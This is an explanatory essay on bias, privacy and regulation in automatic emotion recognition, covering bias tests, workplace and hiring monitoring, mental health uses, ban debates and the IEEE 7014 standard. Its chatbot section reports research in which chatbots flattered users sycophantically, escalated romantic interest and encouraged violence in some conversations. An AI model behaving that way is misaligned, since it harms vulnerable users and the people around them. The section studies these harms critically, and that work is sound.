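*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tests for unequal scores with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with *person* was *emotion word*." The *person* slot takes pairs such as *my mom* and *my dad*, and first names common among African Americans or European Americans. Since only the person changes within a pair, an unbiased system should give both sentences the same score.

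They applied the test to 219 entries from 50 teams in a 2018 competition on emotion in tweets. The teams had to score the sentences as part of a second test set and learned its purpose only afterwards, so they could not adjust their systems to pass. The table gives the number of systems that consistently scored one group higher.

| Score | Higher for women | Higher for men | Neither | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | Neither |
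|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for negative emotions and lower scores for joy and valence. The differences were usually small, averaging 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.34, for one gender pair.

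For the four emotions, systems without a consistent gender difference changed their scores by more than 0.04 on average when the gender changed, compared with about 0.02 for the biased systems. Their changes went in both directions, so they cancelled out in the average difference. These systems also tended to be less accurate on real tweets. A system without a consistent difference is therefore not necessarily safer, and testers should report the typical size of the changes as well as the average difference.

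These systems predate current language models, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. But *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that testers often use the 2018 sentences to check other sentiment and toxicity classifiers. The sentences have been public for years, so they may be in a language model's training data.

The choice of names and templates can also affect the result. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. The models' preferences depended heavily on the sentence. They also varied with the age and popularity of the names, so a difference between *Latoya* and *Amanda* may not be due to race alone. The study did not measure emotion, but it suggests that 11 templates are too few for a general conclusion.

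### Tests on language models

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the gender in 1,000 captions describing people in photographs. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and a Llama model, chose from 26 emotions for both versions of each caption. The researchers then tested whether each model assigned each emotion to men and women equally often.

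The study reports gender bias in three of the six models, although its conclusion says "most". The evidence is weaker than either statement suggests. Only four of the 155 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and about eight would be expected by chance if the models had no bias. But the study does not show that the models are fair either, because the researchers compared totals and ignored which captions formed a pair. Their test could easily miss small but consistent changes.

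They also tried to reduce bias in one of the models, Mistral. Telling it to disregard any gender bias did not help, and adding a pair of example captions raised the number of significant differences from one to five. After they trained it further on 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with the same labels, no significant differences remained. This is weak evidence that the training works, because the model had only one significant difference to begin with.

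Another of their experiments reveals a blind spot in the sentence-pair method. They trained one copy of Mistral on captions about women and another on captions about men, then gave both copies the same 1,000 captions with the gender removed. The copy trained on women predicted suffering 79 times and fear 23 times, compared with 20 and 59 for the other copy. Either copy might give the same answers for "man" and "woman" and so pass a sentence-pair test, while applying patterns learned from one gender to everybody. (Some of the difference may come from the particular photographs in each training set.)

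Other researchers ask a model to take on an identity and report an emotional reaction as that person. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) tested four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model responded to 600 news headlines as 12 invented people who differed in race, gender and age. The models gave Black personas more negative emotions than White personas in 82 of the 84 comparisons that showed a significant difference between the two groups. The pattern also appeared with headlines unrelated to race.

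*From Anger to Joy* (2025) used 110 nationalities and found similar stereotyping. For one event involving the person's parents, a model answered with anger as an American and sadness as a Zambian.

These persona studies show that replacing human annotators with personas is risky. A lexicon maker who asked a model to rate words "as a Black woman" might collect the model's stereotypes and publish them as Black women's perceptions. The studies do not test whether a model misreads the emotions of real Black or Zambian people.

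### Lower accuracy for some groups

Sentence pairs test how a system treats people mentioned in a text. Testing how well it works for people who write or speak requires examples from those people. Mohammad cites low accuracy on African Americans' text and faces as examples of demographic bias. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose study he cites, tested software that guessed people's gender from photographs and found that it performed particularly badly on women with darker skin. Their result makes similar errors in emotion recognition plausible, but does not show how large they would be.

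Evidence on dialect is similarly indirect. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite research in which language software, including programs that identify a text's language, handled text by some racial groups poorly. Such a program could affect an emotion study before any scoring. If the study keeps only posts identified as English, and the program often fails to recognise a dialect as English, the study will lose many of that dialect's speakers.

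The evidence on gender is more direct. In the TalkLife study described earlier, classifiers missed emotions more often in posts by men, as judged by the writers' own mood tags. The group with the higher error rate is not always the one a tester would expect.

Older people may be another such group. Mohammad says they may use language differently from the people in the training data, but he gives no figures for emotion recognition.

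### Autistic people and people with alexithymia

Autistic people may express emotions in ways others do not expect. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions. The two groups only partly overlap. Mohammad argues that existing systems implicitly cater to the neurotypical majority, and that developers should at least say so and report accuracy for these groups separately. He also suggests asking annotators whether they are neurodivergent, if they are comfortable sharing this, and publishing only the totals. He reports no test of how much accuracy differs between these groups and the neurotypical majority.

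Testing emotion recognition on autistic people and people with alexithymia would be difficult because the usual standards for judging accuracy may fail for these groups. Suppose an autistic man is excited but speaks in a flat voice, and neurotypical annotators label him as bored. A system that also labels him as bored would be counted as correct, so its error would not lower the measured accuracy. His own report would be a better standard. But someone with alexithymia has difficulty identifying their own emotions, so even a self-report may be unreliable, and if it disagrees with the system, either could be wrong.

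Researchers can identify people with alexithymia with a questionnaire such as the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, rather than assume that every autistic person has it. They could also collect evidence from these participants that does not depend on naming an emotion, such as a description of what happened or what the person wanted to do next. This evidence could show whether the system's answer was useful to the person, though it would not reveal their true emotion.

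### Do systems teach people which expressions are normal?

Mohammad argues that unequal accuracy can also influence how people express emotion. He writes that a system that recognises only some forms of expression conveys to users that those forms are normal, "implicitly invalidating" the rest. He compares this to animated films, which can spread stereotyped expressions around the world or show audiences how varied expression can be.

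For this to happen, a system must first respond better to some forms of expression than to others. Users must then notice the difference and either conclude that their way of expressing emotion is abnormal or change it. There is some evidence for the unequal responses, but Mohammad offers none that users react this way. AlDahoul and colleagues cite research showing that people respond socially to computers and that chatbots can change the opinions people express. Emotion recognition systems could therefore plausibly influence how people express emotion, but users might also conclude that the software is bad.

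Researchers could test whether voice assistants change how people express emotion and which expressions they consider normal. They could randomly assign people to an assistant that recognises their usual way of expressing frustration or to one that does not, then record both outcomes over several weeks. People may also adapt how they speak without changing their view of what is normal. For example, a call-centre worker whose pay depends on sounding cheerful to a machine has an obvious reason to learn which ways of speaking it rates as cheerful.

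Mohammad's practical advice is sound even if the effect on norms turns out to be small. He recommends collecting data from varied sources and limiting the number of examples per person, because a few people write a large share of social media posts. In one study of loneliness, he and his colleagues kept at most three tweets from each writer. Such limits stop prolific writers from dominating the data, but they do not add people who are missing from it.

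### Measuring differences without reinforcing them

Reporting accuracy separately for each group (disaggregated data) is the most direct way to find unequal accuracy. Anti-discrimination law may give developers another reason to look for it. But to produce these figures, developers need to know who belongs to which group, and that creates other problems.

Asking people about their race, gender or health can intrude on their privacy, and governments and companies have used such information against minorities. Guessing is often worse, because a program that infers gender from a first name will misgender some people and can't recognise those who are neither men nor women. The names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus work well enough as signals of race in invented sentences, but a real person called Jasmine could be of any race.

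Guessing can also spoil the measurement. Suppose a system is 80% accurate for group A and 60% accurate for group B, and the groups are equally large. If a program assigns 20% of each group to the other at random, the measured accuracies will be:

**group A: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%**

**group B: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%**

The gap appears to be 12 percentage points when it is really 20. Non-random errors could also make the gap look too large. For example, if the program identifies members of group B only by their dialect, it will miss those who write standard English, whose emotions the system may recognise accurately.

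Publishing the results risks encouraging essentialism about groups, the belief that a category such as race has a fixed inner nature that explains how its members behave. The headline "Men's emotions are harder to read" makes the problem sound like a fact about men, while "This classifier missed more of the emotions that men reported" attributes the same finding to the system and its data. Mohammad asks researchers to explain that race is a social construct but that people's ideas about it have real consequences.

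He also suggests ways to reduce the other risks:

- **Ask with consent.** People can describe themselves in their own words and later have their information deleted. A company could do this with a paid group of volunteers instead of collecting such details from all its users. Researchers still have to respect the answers, since later users of the data often ignore self-descriptions or merge them into standard categories.
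- **Measure the relevant feature.** Testers can compare a camera system's accuracy across skin tones instead of races, or a text system's accuracy across grammatical genders instead of the writers' own genders. This avoids assigning people to social categories, and it may point more directly to the cause.

Measuring a feature works best when that feature causes the error. If a camera captures too little detail on dark skin, grouping people by skin tone should reveal the problem. But if annotators labelled faces as angry because they perceived the people as Black, skin tone is only part of what they reacted to. In that case, voluntary self-descriptions are more useful, although people who distrust the project may decline to take part.

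Developers can check lexicon entries and run sentence pairs through a system without collecting anyone's personal data, so privacy is no reason to skip these tests.

### Intersecting identities

Separate figures for each race and each gender can still hide a problem. Suppose a system has these accuracies for four equally large groups:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
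| Group B | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both groups together | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The system is 80% accurate for each gender and each group taken separately, but it makes three times as many errors for women in group B as for women in group A.

Mohammad relates this to intersectional invisibility, a term from psychology. People who belong to several disadvantaged groups may not seem typical of any of them, so researchers and advocates often overlook them. He adds that quantitative researchers tend to prefer neat, large categories, which makes the problem worse.

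Combinations of social groups are easy to test with invented identities. AlDahoul and colleagues crossed race, gender and age, and *From Anger to Joy* combined nationality with gender. Testing combinations with real people soon requires large samples. If a system is about 80% accurate, a tester needs examples from roughly 250 people to estimate its accuracy for one combination to within five percentage points. Twelve combinations would require about 3,000 people. If a combination makes up 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 25,000 people to include 250 from that group.

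Testers can recruit members of small groups directly, but this places an extra burden on people who may already have reasons to be cautious about sharing their data. Detailed results for a very small group may also make its members identifiable. No test can cover every combination, so developers have to decide which groups an error would harm most. Mohammad advises involving marginalised people in a system's design. This is useful because they may know of failures that developers would not think to test for.

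## Applying emotion measures to people

Marginalised people can influence a system only if developers consult them before the main decisions are final. Mohammad wants developers to start even earlier by asking why they want to automate a task at all, who will benefit, and whether the system will shift power from people who already have a lot to people who have less. He also asks how they could redesign the task to help those most in need.

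The answers often depend less on the software than on who receives its results. Suppose a company buys a program that looks for signs of distress in work messages. In one version, managers, who already decide on pay and dismissals, get a weekly list of distressed employees. In another, only the employee sees the result, along with a counsellor's phone number. Both versions could use the same model, with the same accuracy, and the company might later be able to switch from the second to the first by changing a setting.

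### Principles for use

Mohammad follows the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian in treating privacy as a matter of choice rather than secrecy. Someone may tell a colleague that she is miserable and still object to software that infers this for her employer. Mohammad describes continuously gathering emotion data from large numbers of people, without meaningful consent, as "an invasion of privacy, harmful to the individual, and dangerous to society".

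In *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, Ong (2021) argues that consent requires people to know exactly how an organisation will use their data, and to be able to opt out and have earlier data destroyed. He recommends prominent signs in public spaces, where it may be impractical to ask everyone, though a sign offers little choice to a commuter who has no other way to reach the platform.

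Consent also covers only the purpose that people agreed to. Ong imagines a bank that analyses customers' emotions to improve its service and later uses the same data to predict who will repay a loan. The customers never agreed to this use, and the data may not be valid for predicting repayment. He therefore wants organisations to set a specific purpose in advance, and "to better understand our customers" would be too vague.

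Consent is weakest when people have the most to lose by refusing. If 980 of a company's 1,000 employees agree to the use of a distress detector, the other 20 stand out, and their managers may wonder what they are hiding. Employees can choose freely only if refusing won't harm them, which probably means that managers must not know who refused.

Mohammad asks organisations to tell everyone affected which decisions they have partly or wholly automated. He also wants chatbots to begin by saying that they are artificial, though he notes that some studies found that this had negative effects.

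People should also be able to contest a result. Mohammad cites Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, who argue that this matters more than being able to see how a system works. One tool he suggests would show people the input most similar to theirs that would have received a different label. For emotions, this could backfire, because a job applicant labelled unenthusiastic might learn only that she should have smiled more.

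A job applicant whom a system labels as distracted would find it hard to prove the label wrong. Her own account is usually the best evidence of how she felt, but the employer may discount it because she wants the job. To explain why she seemed distracted, she might have to reveal that her child is ill, and so give up more privacy than she had lost to the system. A workable rule would be to discard a disputed label unless other evidence supports it.

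Many organisations promise to report only averages, which protects individuals less than it appears to. Suppose that a team of five has an average valence of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. One member goes on leave, and the average of the other four is 0.4. If their scores have not changed, anyone can work out the absent member's score:

**(5 × 0.2) − (4 × 0.4) = −0.6**

Larger groups make this calculation harder, but the results can still affect people who opted out. If the company learns that its warehouse staff are angry, it could improve their conditions or start looking for union organisers, and either choice affects everyone in the warehouse. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Mohammad quotes, compares individuals to sardines and argues that the shoal needs protection because the net is there to catch all of it. Individual consent cannot protect the whole group, because 90 people who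 agree may reveal enough about the ten who do not.

The risks are greatest when a government does the monitoring. Mohammad warns that authorities could use emotion recognition to find and suppress dissidents. They could also use it to get around the right against self-incrimination, since software can analyse a suspect's face even if the suspect stays silent.

Mohammad advises against using AER for fully automated decisions. AER may help a person decide, as one source of information among many, but he adds that a system's output can inappropriately bias that person's judgement.

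### Screening 1,000 employees for distress

Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 employees are distressed. The detector flags 80% of distressed people (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just a tenth of the employees who are not distressed, but they outnumber distressed employees 19 to 1.

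A single accuracy figure would hide this. The detector is right about 895 of the 1,000 people, or 89.5%. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless, but it would be right about 950, or 95%.

The share of correct flags also depends on where an organisation uses the detector. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are distressed, it would correctly flag 400 of them and wrongly flag 50 others, so 89% of its flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully report that result to an employer, even though most flags in the employer's own workforce would be wrong. For 80% of the flags in the company to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only ten people, which would require a specificity of about 99%.

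Repeated screening adds false alarms. If the errors were independent from week to week, an employee who was never distressed would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag in ten weeks. In practice, the detector would probably keep flagging the same people, such as those who write curt messages, and a manager might mistake the repeated flags for confirmation. Single scores are also often less reliable than in this example, and some groups may face more errors than others.

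Human review helps only if the reviewer has other evidence, enough time and the authority to reject a flag, and knows that about 70% of flags are wrong. A reviewer who accepts every flag will treat 95 people as distressed when they are not. One who speaks privately to all 135 flagged people can correct many of these mistakes, but the 95 then have to discuss their feelings with someone from work. The reviewer will not learn about the ten people the detector missed unless employees can ask for help without being flagged.

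The harm from these errors depends on what follows a flag. If it leads only to an offer of free counselling, most of the 95 can decline and lose little. The same error rate is unacceptable if a manager takes away someone's responsibilities because of a flag.

### Harms that accuracy would not remove

A perfect detector would flag exactly the 50 distressed employees. This would eliminate false alarms but worsen the loss of privacy. An employee can plausibly deny an unreliable detector's result, but a perfect detector would reveal a depression she had chosen to keep from her employer. Managers could then pass her over for promotion because of it.

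Pressure to perform emotions would also remain. Sociologists use the term emotional labour for managing one's feelings, or the display of them, to meet an employer's expectations, as when a shop assistant smiles at a rude customer. Employees monitored by a camera that measured expressions perfectly would be rewarded for acting cheerful all day. If a future device could detect the feelings themselves, acting would no longer help, and employees would be under pressure to change how they felt.

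The more an employer's decisions depend on a cheerfulness score, the more reason employees have to fake cheerfulness, which makes a high score weaker evidence of their well-being.

More accurate emotion recognition makes it easier to manipulate people. Mohammad notes that people buy more when they are sad, so a company that can detect sadness can choose the best moment to advertise. A political campaign could do the same to influence votes. He is more favourable towards using emotion recognition to help people stop smoking or follow public health advice in a pandemic.

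Using emotion measures to influence people can be manipulative even when the goal is good. Someone who installs an app to stop smoking has chosen the goal and knows that the app will message her when she seems stressed. If a government secretly timed its health messages in the same way, its aim might be just as good, but the people it influenced would not have consented. Mohammad's advice to consider context and consent is sound, though he does not say when influence becomes manipulation.

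### Hiring and workplace monitoring

Companies have wanted to measure employees' moods for years. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that an executive at WeWork, a provider of shared offices, once proposed tracking moods with cameras and microphones. The company's prototype gave a high happiness score to an uncomfortable smile. In the past few years, Microsoft has filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, and Amazon and Nvidia have filed others for inferring emotions from voices or other audio. Toohey's *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (2026) describes a Meta patent for a device that would infer feelings from signs such as sighs and laughter.

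Companies never commercialise most patents, so these show only what they have considered. But some products already exist. According to The Irish Times, the start-up Imentiv AI offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices.

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), a University of Michigan study of how workers see the technology, is based on interviews of about 90 minutes each with 15 US workers. Six knew their employers had used emotion recognition on them. The other nine imagined it as an addition to monitoring they already experienced, for example, as security cameras that could also detect moods.

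Participants in a study by Roemmich and colleagues saw emotion recognition as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers propose a right to "emotional privacy". They also found that workers may perform emotional labour, displaying the feelings expected of them, both because their employer is checking and to hide their real feelings.

Also in 2023, *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, analysed written answers from 395 US adults. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves from emotion recognition at work, even though the survey had first presented scenarios in which the technology might help. The researchers deliberately recruited extra people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness, so the figure is not a national estimate.

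Participants who did see benefits, such as support for their well-being or less biased decisions, also had many concerns. Some expected to adapt by performing emotions, and others expected to refuse, for instance by quitting. The University of Michigan quotes one participant with several health conditions, who said that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

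These studies are good evidence of what workers fear and why, but weaker evidence of how often the harms occur, because most interviewees, and probably many survey respondents, were describing what they expected to happen. Some employers also use emotion recognition without telling staff, which makes its effects harder to study.

Job applicants have less power than employees to object. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), Nazanin Andalibi, a co-author of both studies, describes interviews with 14 US job seekers who had been through job interviews that used emotion recognition. They worried that a system would require women to smile more, that companies would sell or leak its conclusions, and that they had to display emotions in unnatural ways. They appreciated being able to record their answers remotely at a time that suited them, which does not require emotion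 recognition.

Even an accurate measure of an applicant's emotions might not help an employer choose, because someone who is nervous in an interview may be calm at work. Mohammad similarly finds little or no evidence that personality tests improve hiring decisions, even when they identify traits correctly. An employer would need to show that the emotion score predicts job performance, not just that it matches the applicant's mood.

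Some employers analyse messages instead of faces. Green (2026) reports in *Employee listening* that software can detect a fall in a team's mood from email and the workplace messaging service Slack, but cannot show whether the workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gives the example of staff turnover rising from 8% to 10%. The employer cannot know whether one poor manager is responsible without asking people whether they plan to stay, and why.

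Anna Tavis of New York University takes the opposite view and expects data from communication systems to replace much of what surveys do now. She considers surveys inaccurate because they record opinions at a single moment. That criticism is fair, but continuous data are still hard to interpret. Employees may also write more carefully if their employer reads their messages, which would make the data less frank than the employer hoped.

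Another mood score would do little for an employer that does not act on what its staff have already said, and this inaction may be a bigger problem than a shortage of measurements. In a 2026 survey that Green cites, 71% of employees said that their organisation shared survey results, but only 51% said that improvements followed.

### Mental health support

Emotion recognition is easier to justify in health care, where a patient and a clinician usually want the same thing. With the patient's agreement, a program could turn months of diary entries into a record of moods for them to discuss. Mohammad supports this kind of use if the technology stays in an assistive role and the clinician also uses other information. A patient can correct the record in conversation, which is much harder for a job applicant to do in an interview.

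Depression, Parkinson's disease and Alzheimer's disease can all affect a person's emotional life, and Mohammad says that existing emotion recognition systems cannot handle such variation. A system tested mainly on healthy people might mistake the reduced facial movement of a patient with Parkinson's for sadness. This is a reason to test systems on people with the relevant condition and compare the results with each patient's usual behaviour.

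Detection also creates a duty to respond. Mohammad asks what should happen when a system detects a high risk of suicide, and whether anyone should use automatic systems where an error may do immeasurable harm. In the earlier example, a counsellor seeing 15 new people a week would need nine weeks to see all 135 flagged employees. Some of the 40 distressed people would wait weeks behind others who did not need help. An organisation should therefore arrange support before it starts screening people.

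Health information is valuable to others. Mohammad gives the example of an insurer that raises someone's premium because a system has used their social media posts to classify them, rightly or wrongly, as probably having a mental health condition. The organisers of a 2021 research competition on predicting suicide risk kept the data in a secure environment to reduce the risk of leaks.

Andalibi is more sceptical of emotion recognition in health care. She writes in Interactions that proponents expect it to remove clinicians' biases and improve diagnosis, but that patients could lose influence over their own care. For example, a doctor might trust a low distress score over a patient who says she is in despair. Whether the tool supports or undermines a patient therefore depends on whether the doctor believes the patient or the score when they disagree.

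### Chatbots that respond to users' emotions

In workplaces and clinics, a person can usually review an emotion score before acting on it. A chatbot, however, infers a user's emotions and adapts its answer within the same exchange, often without producing a separate score. Nobody reviews the inference, and the user may not know about it.

Chatbots still need some ability to recognise emotions. Mohammad argues that without it, they would give offensive and unempathetic answers, such as a joke to someone who has just described a death. But it is difficult to respond to a feeling without exploiting or reinforcing it.

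In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research has neglected such risks. They define affective safety as covering harms that would not exist, or would be very different, if people had no emotions. Many of these harms build up over weeks or months. For example, hundreds of reassuring answers could make someone dependent on the chatbot or less able to accept disagreement, even if each answer is harmless on its own.

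Their main concern is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users whether or not the users are right. Developers often train models on people's ratings of individual answers, and raters reward warmth and agreement. The ratings don't measure the effect of a long relationship.

Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 391,000 chat messages from people who had bad experiences with chatbots and from the chatbots they used. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They were 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. In a third of conversations involving violent thoughts, they encouraged or helped with violence.

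The researchers selected these people because something had gone wrong, so the figures do not show how often chatbots harm users in general. They also do not show that sycophancy caused the harm, since successful conversations might contain plenty of it too. Ifländer and colleagues cite other research with more direct evidence, in which people who had interacted with sycophantic systems became more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to resolve it. This can also harm a friend or partner who never used the chatbot.

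Another risk is that users become attached to an AI companion. When the company behind the companion app Replika changed its policy, users felt they were dealing with a different being and reported mourning the old one. In further experiments, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their AI than to their best human friend. An ordinary software update can distress such users, and a company could exploit their attachment to sell subscriptions.

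Some of these harms can occur without emotion recognition. A chatbot can agree with everything a user says without detecting any feeling, and people become attached to fictional characters that cannot perceive them. But recognition can strengthen both effects by helping a chatbot offer comfort when a user most wants it. It can also reduce harm if the chatbot recognises a crisis and directs the user to a person who can help. Removing the ability altogether would therefore be a poor remedy.

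Disclosure and consent give chatbot users limited protection. Ifländer and colleagues cite a study in which some people still perceived a chatbot as human after being told it was not, and they doubt that a factual notice can undo an emotional attachment. Consent given on the first day may also mean little after a year of daily conversations. Users' satisfaction ratings are not a reliable check either, because people may enjoy the behaviour that harms them. Developers need tests that follow whole conversations over time and measure outcomes such as users' contact with friends and their ability to stop using the chatbot.

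### The dispute over prohibition

Some critics want to ban automatic emotion recognition. Article 19, a human rights organisation, called for a ban in a 2021 report on the technology in China. In 2019 Kate Crawford and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed a narrower ban, which Ong quotes as covering "decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities".

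The best argument for prohibition is that the usual safeguards fail where people most need them. Applicants and suspects cannot freely refuse, and the organisation that benefits from the system also decides how carefully to limit it. Better accuracy would not change this. Roemmich and colleagues argue that neither technical nor policy measures can prevent many of the harms, so organisations should refuse to use the technology. They cite as a precedent a 1988 US law that banned most private employers from using lie detectors.

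A complete ban could take away a mood diary that a patient had chosen, or a chatbot's ability to detect a crisis. Crawford's narrower proposal avoids most of these problems. A ban would also not free job applicants from bias, because human interviewers judge enthusiasm from faces and voices and have their own prejudices. But it could limit how many applicants one source of bias affects, since a biased product can affect applicants to every company that buys it, while a biased interviewer affects only one employer's applicants.

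Mohammad prefers to judge each use in its context. The two versions of the distress detector show why, because a single rule would be either too strict for one or too lenient for the other. But the judge is usually the developer or employer who wants the system, and Mohammad himself warns of "ethics washing", or paying attention to ethics only for appearances. Uses can also change after approval, as in the bank example. Case-by-case judgement is therefore much more convincing if the judge is independent and reviews the use whenever its purpose changes.

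Ong concentrates on how responsibility is divided between developers and operators. Developers must show that a system is scientifically valid, minimise its biases, make sure it works for new groups of people, and be open about its limits. Operators, the organisations that use the system, must keep to a stated purpose, obtain consent, protect the data and check whether the actual effects match the intended ones. For instance, a school might introduce software that measures pupils' engagement in order to improve its teaching, but teachers might then start marking down pupils with attention problems.

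This division prevents each side from blaming the other. A developer may train a system on young adults, and an employer may then want to use it on older workers. The employer cannot inspect the model, and the developer has no data on those workers. Ong holds the employer responsible for deciding to use the system, but says the employer should demand proof from the developer, and supply the data to test the system, before signing a contract. Tavis places more of the responsibility on employers and told Green that "you can't blame the vendor". Her rule is simpler, but it gives vendors less reason to test their products.

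The weakness of Ong's approach is that the people whose emotions the system analyses are not parties to the contract. He acknowledges that an applicant's interests may conflict with an employer's but does not say how to weigh them, and he asks regulators to give special attention to cases where people cannot opt out. Yet his first principle is that the system must benefit the person analysed more than it harms them. Applied strictly, this would rule out most emotion recognition in hiring, because a rejected applicant gains little or nothing from it, and would bring his position on hiring close to Crawford's.

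Defenders of workplace monitoring argue that it can reveal distress managers would otherwise miss and make hiring depend less on interviewers' prejudices. *A Survey of Passive Sensing for Workplace Wellbeing and Productivity* broadly favours using sensors to support employees but concedes that misuse could damage their privacy and trust. Jeffrey Stanton of Syracuse University told The Irish Times that cameras that track expressions could be useful if employers involve workers in the decision and do not use the results for "negative feedback".

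Stanton's conditions would remove some of the worst uses, but employees would have to trust their employer to keep to them. Roemmich and colleagues found in 2023 that claims that emotion recognition tools improve results for organisations had little scientific support, and Andalibi argues that such tools ignore the deeper causes of poor well-being at work. An employer that wants to help distressed staff can offer confidential counselling to everyone and reduce excessive workloads without detecting anyone's emotions.

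A company with many sites could test the claimed benefits in a randomised trial. It could assign some sites to the version of the detector that informs only the employee and others to ordinary counselling without detection, then compare well-being, sick leave and resignations. Participation would have to be voluntary, which would limit how far the results applied to workplaces where it is compulsory. Evidence that the detector helps would not be enough to justify employers imposing it.

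On present evidence, the case for prohibition is strongest where an organisation can penalise people for their emotions and they cannot safely refuse, as in hiring, discipline and policing. Mohammad's case-by-case approach, combined with Ong's duties, fits better where people choose a tool and control its results. The hardest cases lie between these two. For example, the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons, and an employer could present even the version of the distress detector that reports to managers as a health measure.

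## From voluntary principles to standards and law

The law now partly determines whether an employer may present a distress detector as a health measure. The EU and California both restrict emotion recognition at work, but their laws cover only some methods and some people. Elsewhere, people depend on developers and employers to follow voluntary principles.

### Documents, licences and conference rules

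A datasheet for an emotion lexicon would record who rated the words and when, what question they answered, and which answers the makers discarded. A model card for an emotion classifier would list its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups. Makers face no penalty for leaving these details out, even though without them a user could mistake a lexicon of the emotions words evoke for one of the emotions people associate with them.

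Licences can go further and forbid particular uses. The maker of a lexicon could allow research but forbid using it to score individual employees or job applicants. This would be hard to enforce, because a company can easily copy a word list into its own software, and outsiders would see at most the resulting scores.

Conferences have more influence over researchers, who need to publish. Since about 2022, the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, have asked authors to complete a checklist that includes questions about annotators' instructions, pay, consent and demographics. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. The checklist does not affect a company that sells a product without publishing a paper about it.

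### What researchers report about annotators

In *Emotion Analysis in NLP*, Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues (2024) reviewed 154 papers from 2014 to 2022 in the ACL's online collection. They began with 438 papers and kept mainly those with more citations than the median, so the review describes more influential work. More than 50 of the papers created a dataset. Only a few mentioned collecting annotators' demographics, and most of those did not use the information in their methods. Readers of the other papers could not check whether, for example, most annotators were young men.

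Researchers had also used a narrow set of emotion labels, most often Ekman's six, followed by Plutchik's eight. Many papers used "recognition", "detection" and "classification" for the same task.

The review serves as a baseline but can't test whether researchers follow Mohammad's advice, because most of these papers were already out when the final version of his ethics sheet appeared in June 2022. The ACL checklist was also new. Some researchers may have collected demographics without mentioning them. Repeating the count for papers published since 2023 would show whether the checklist and the ethics sheet have changed what researchers report, although reporting could improve without any change to the systems.

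### The charge of ethics washing

Like Mohammad, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has warned of ethics washing. In 2019 he made that charge about the ethics guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He objected that the group had removed the term "red lines" for uses that should never be allowed. On this view, voluntary principles can do harm if they persuade legislators that a ban is unnecessary.

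The charge is hard to prove because it concerns motives. It is easier to ask whether a commitment could ever require the organisation to give anything up. Suppose a vendor publishes a model card showing that its distress detector works poorly for people over 50, then sells it to a company whose staff are mostly over 50. The vendor has documented the system properly, but the workers are no better off.

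Even so, the workers' union could use the published figure to argue against the purchase. The best defence of voluntary documentation is that it gives outsiders something to check. Zad and colleagues could correct the NRC Emotion Lexicon entry by entry only because its makers had released it. Documentation is a much weaker safeguard where nobody outside the organisation has both access and a reason to look, as with most software that employers use on their own staff.

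### The IEEE 7014 standard

A technical standard is more formal than a set of principles, and a buyer can write it into a contract. In June 2024, the engineering association IEEE published its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014), which sets out guidance and actions for developing, deploying and decommissioning systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. The standard's working group says the aim is to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

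The standard applies to systems that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. It covers these systems whatever type of data they use, so it includes a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words. The standard also covers decommissioning, which is useful given how distressed Replika's users were when the company changed its policy.

In February 2026, IEEE's board approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI products marketed as companions, assistants or "empathic partners" (IEEE, 2026). Both standards are voluntary, so a company that ignores them may lose customers but cannot be fined for it. An employer could require a vendor to follow IEEE 7014, in line with Ong's advice to demand proof before signing a contract, but its employees have no contract with the vendor to rely on.

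### The EU ban at work and in education

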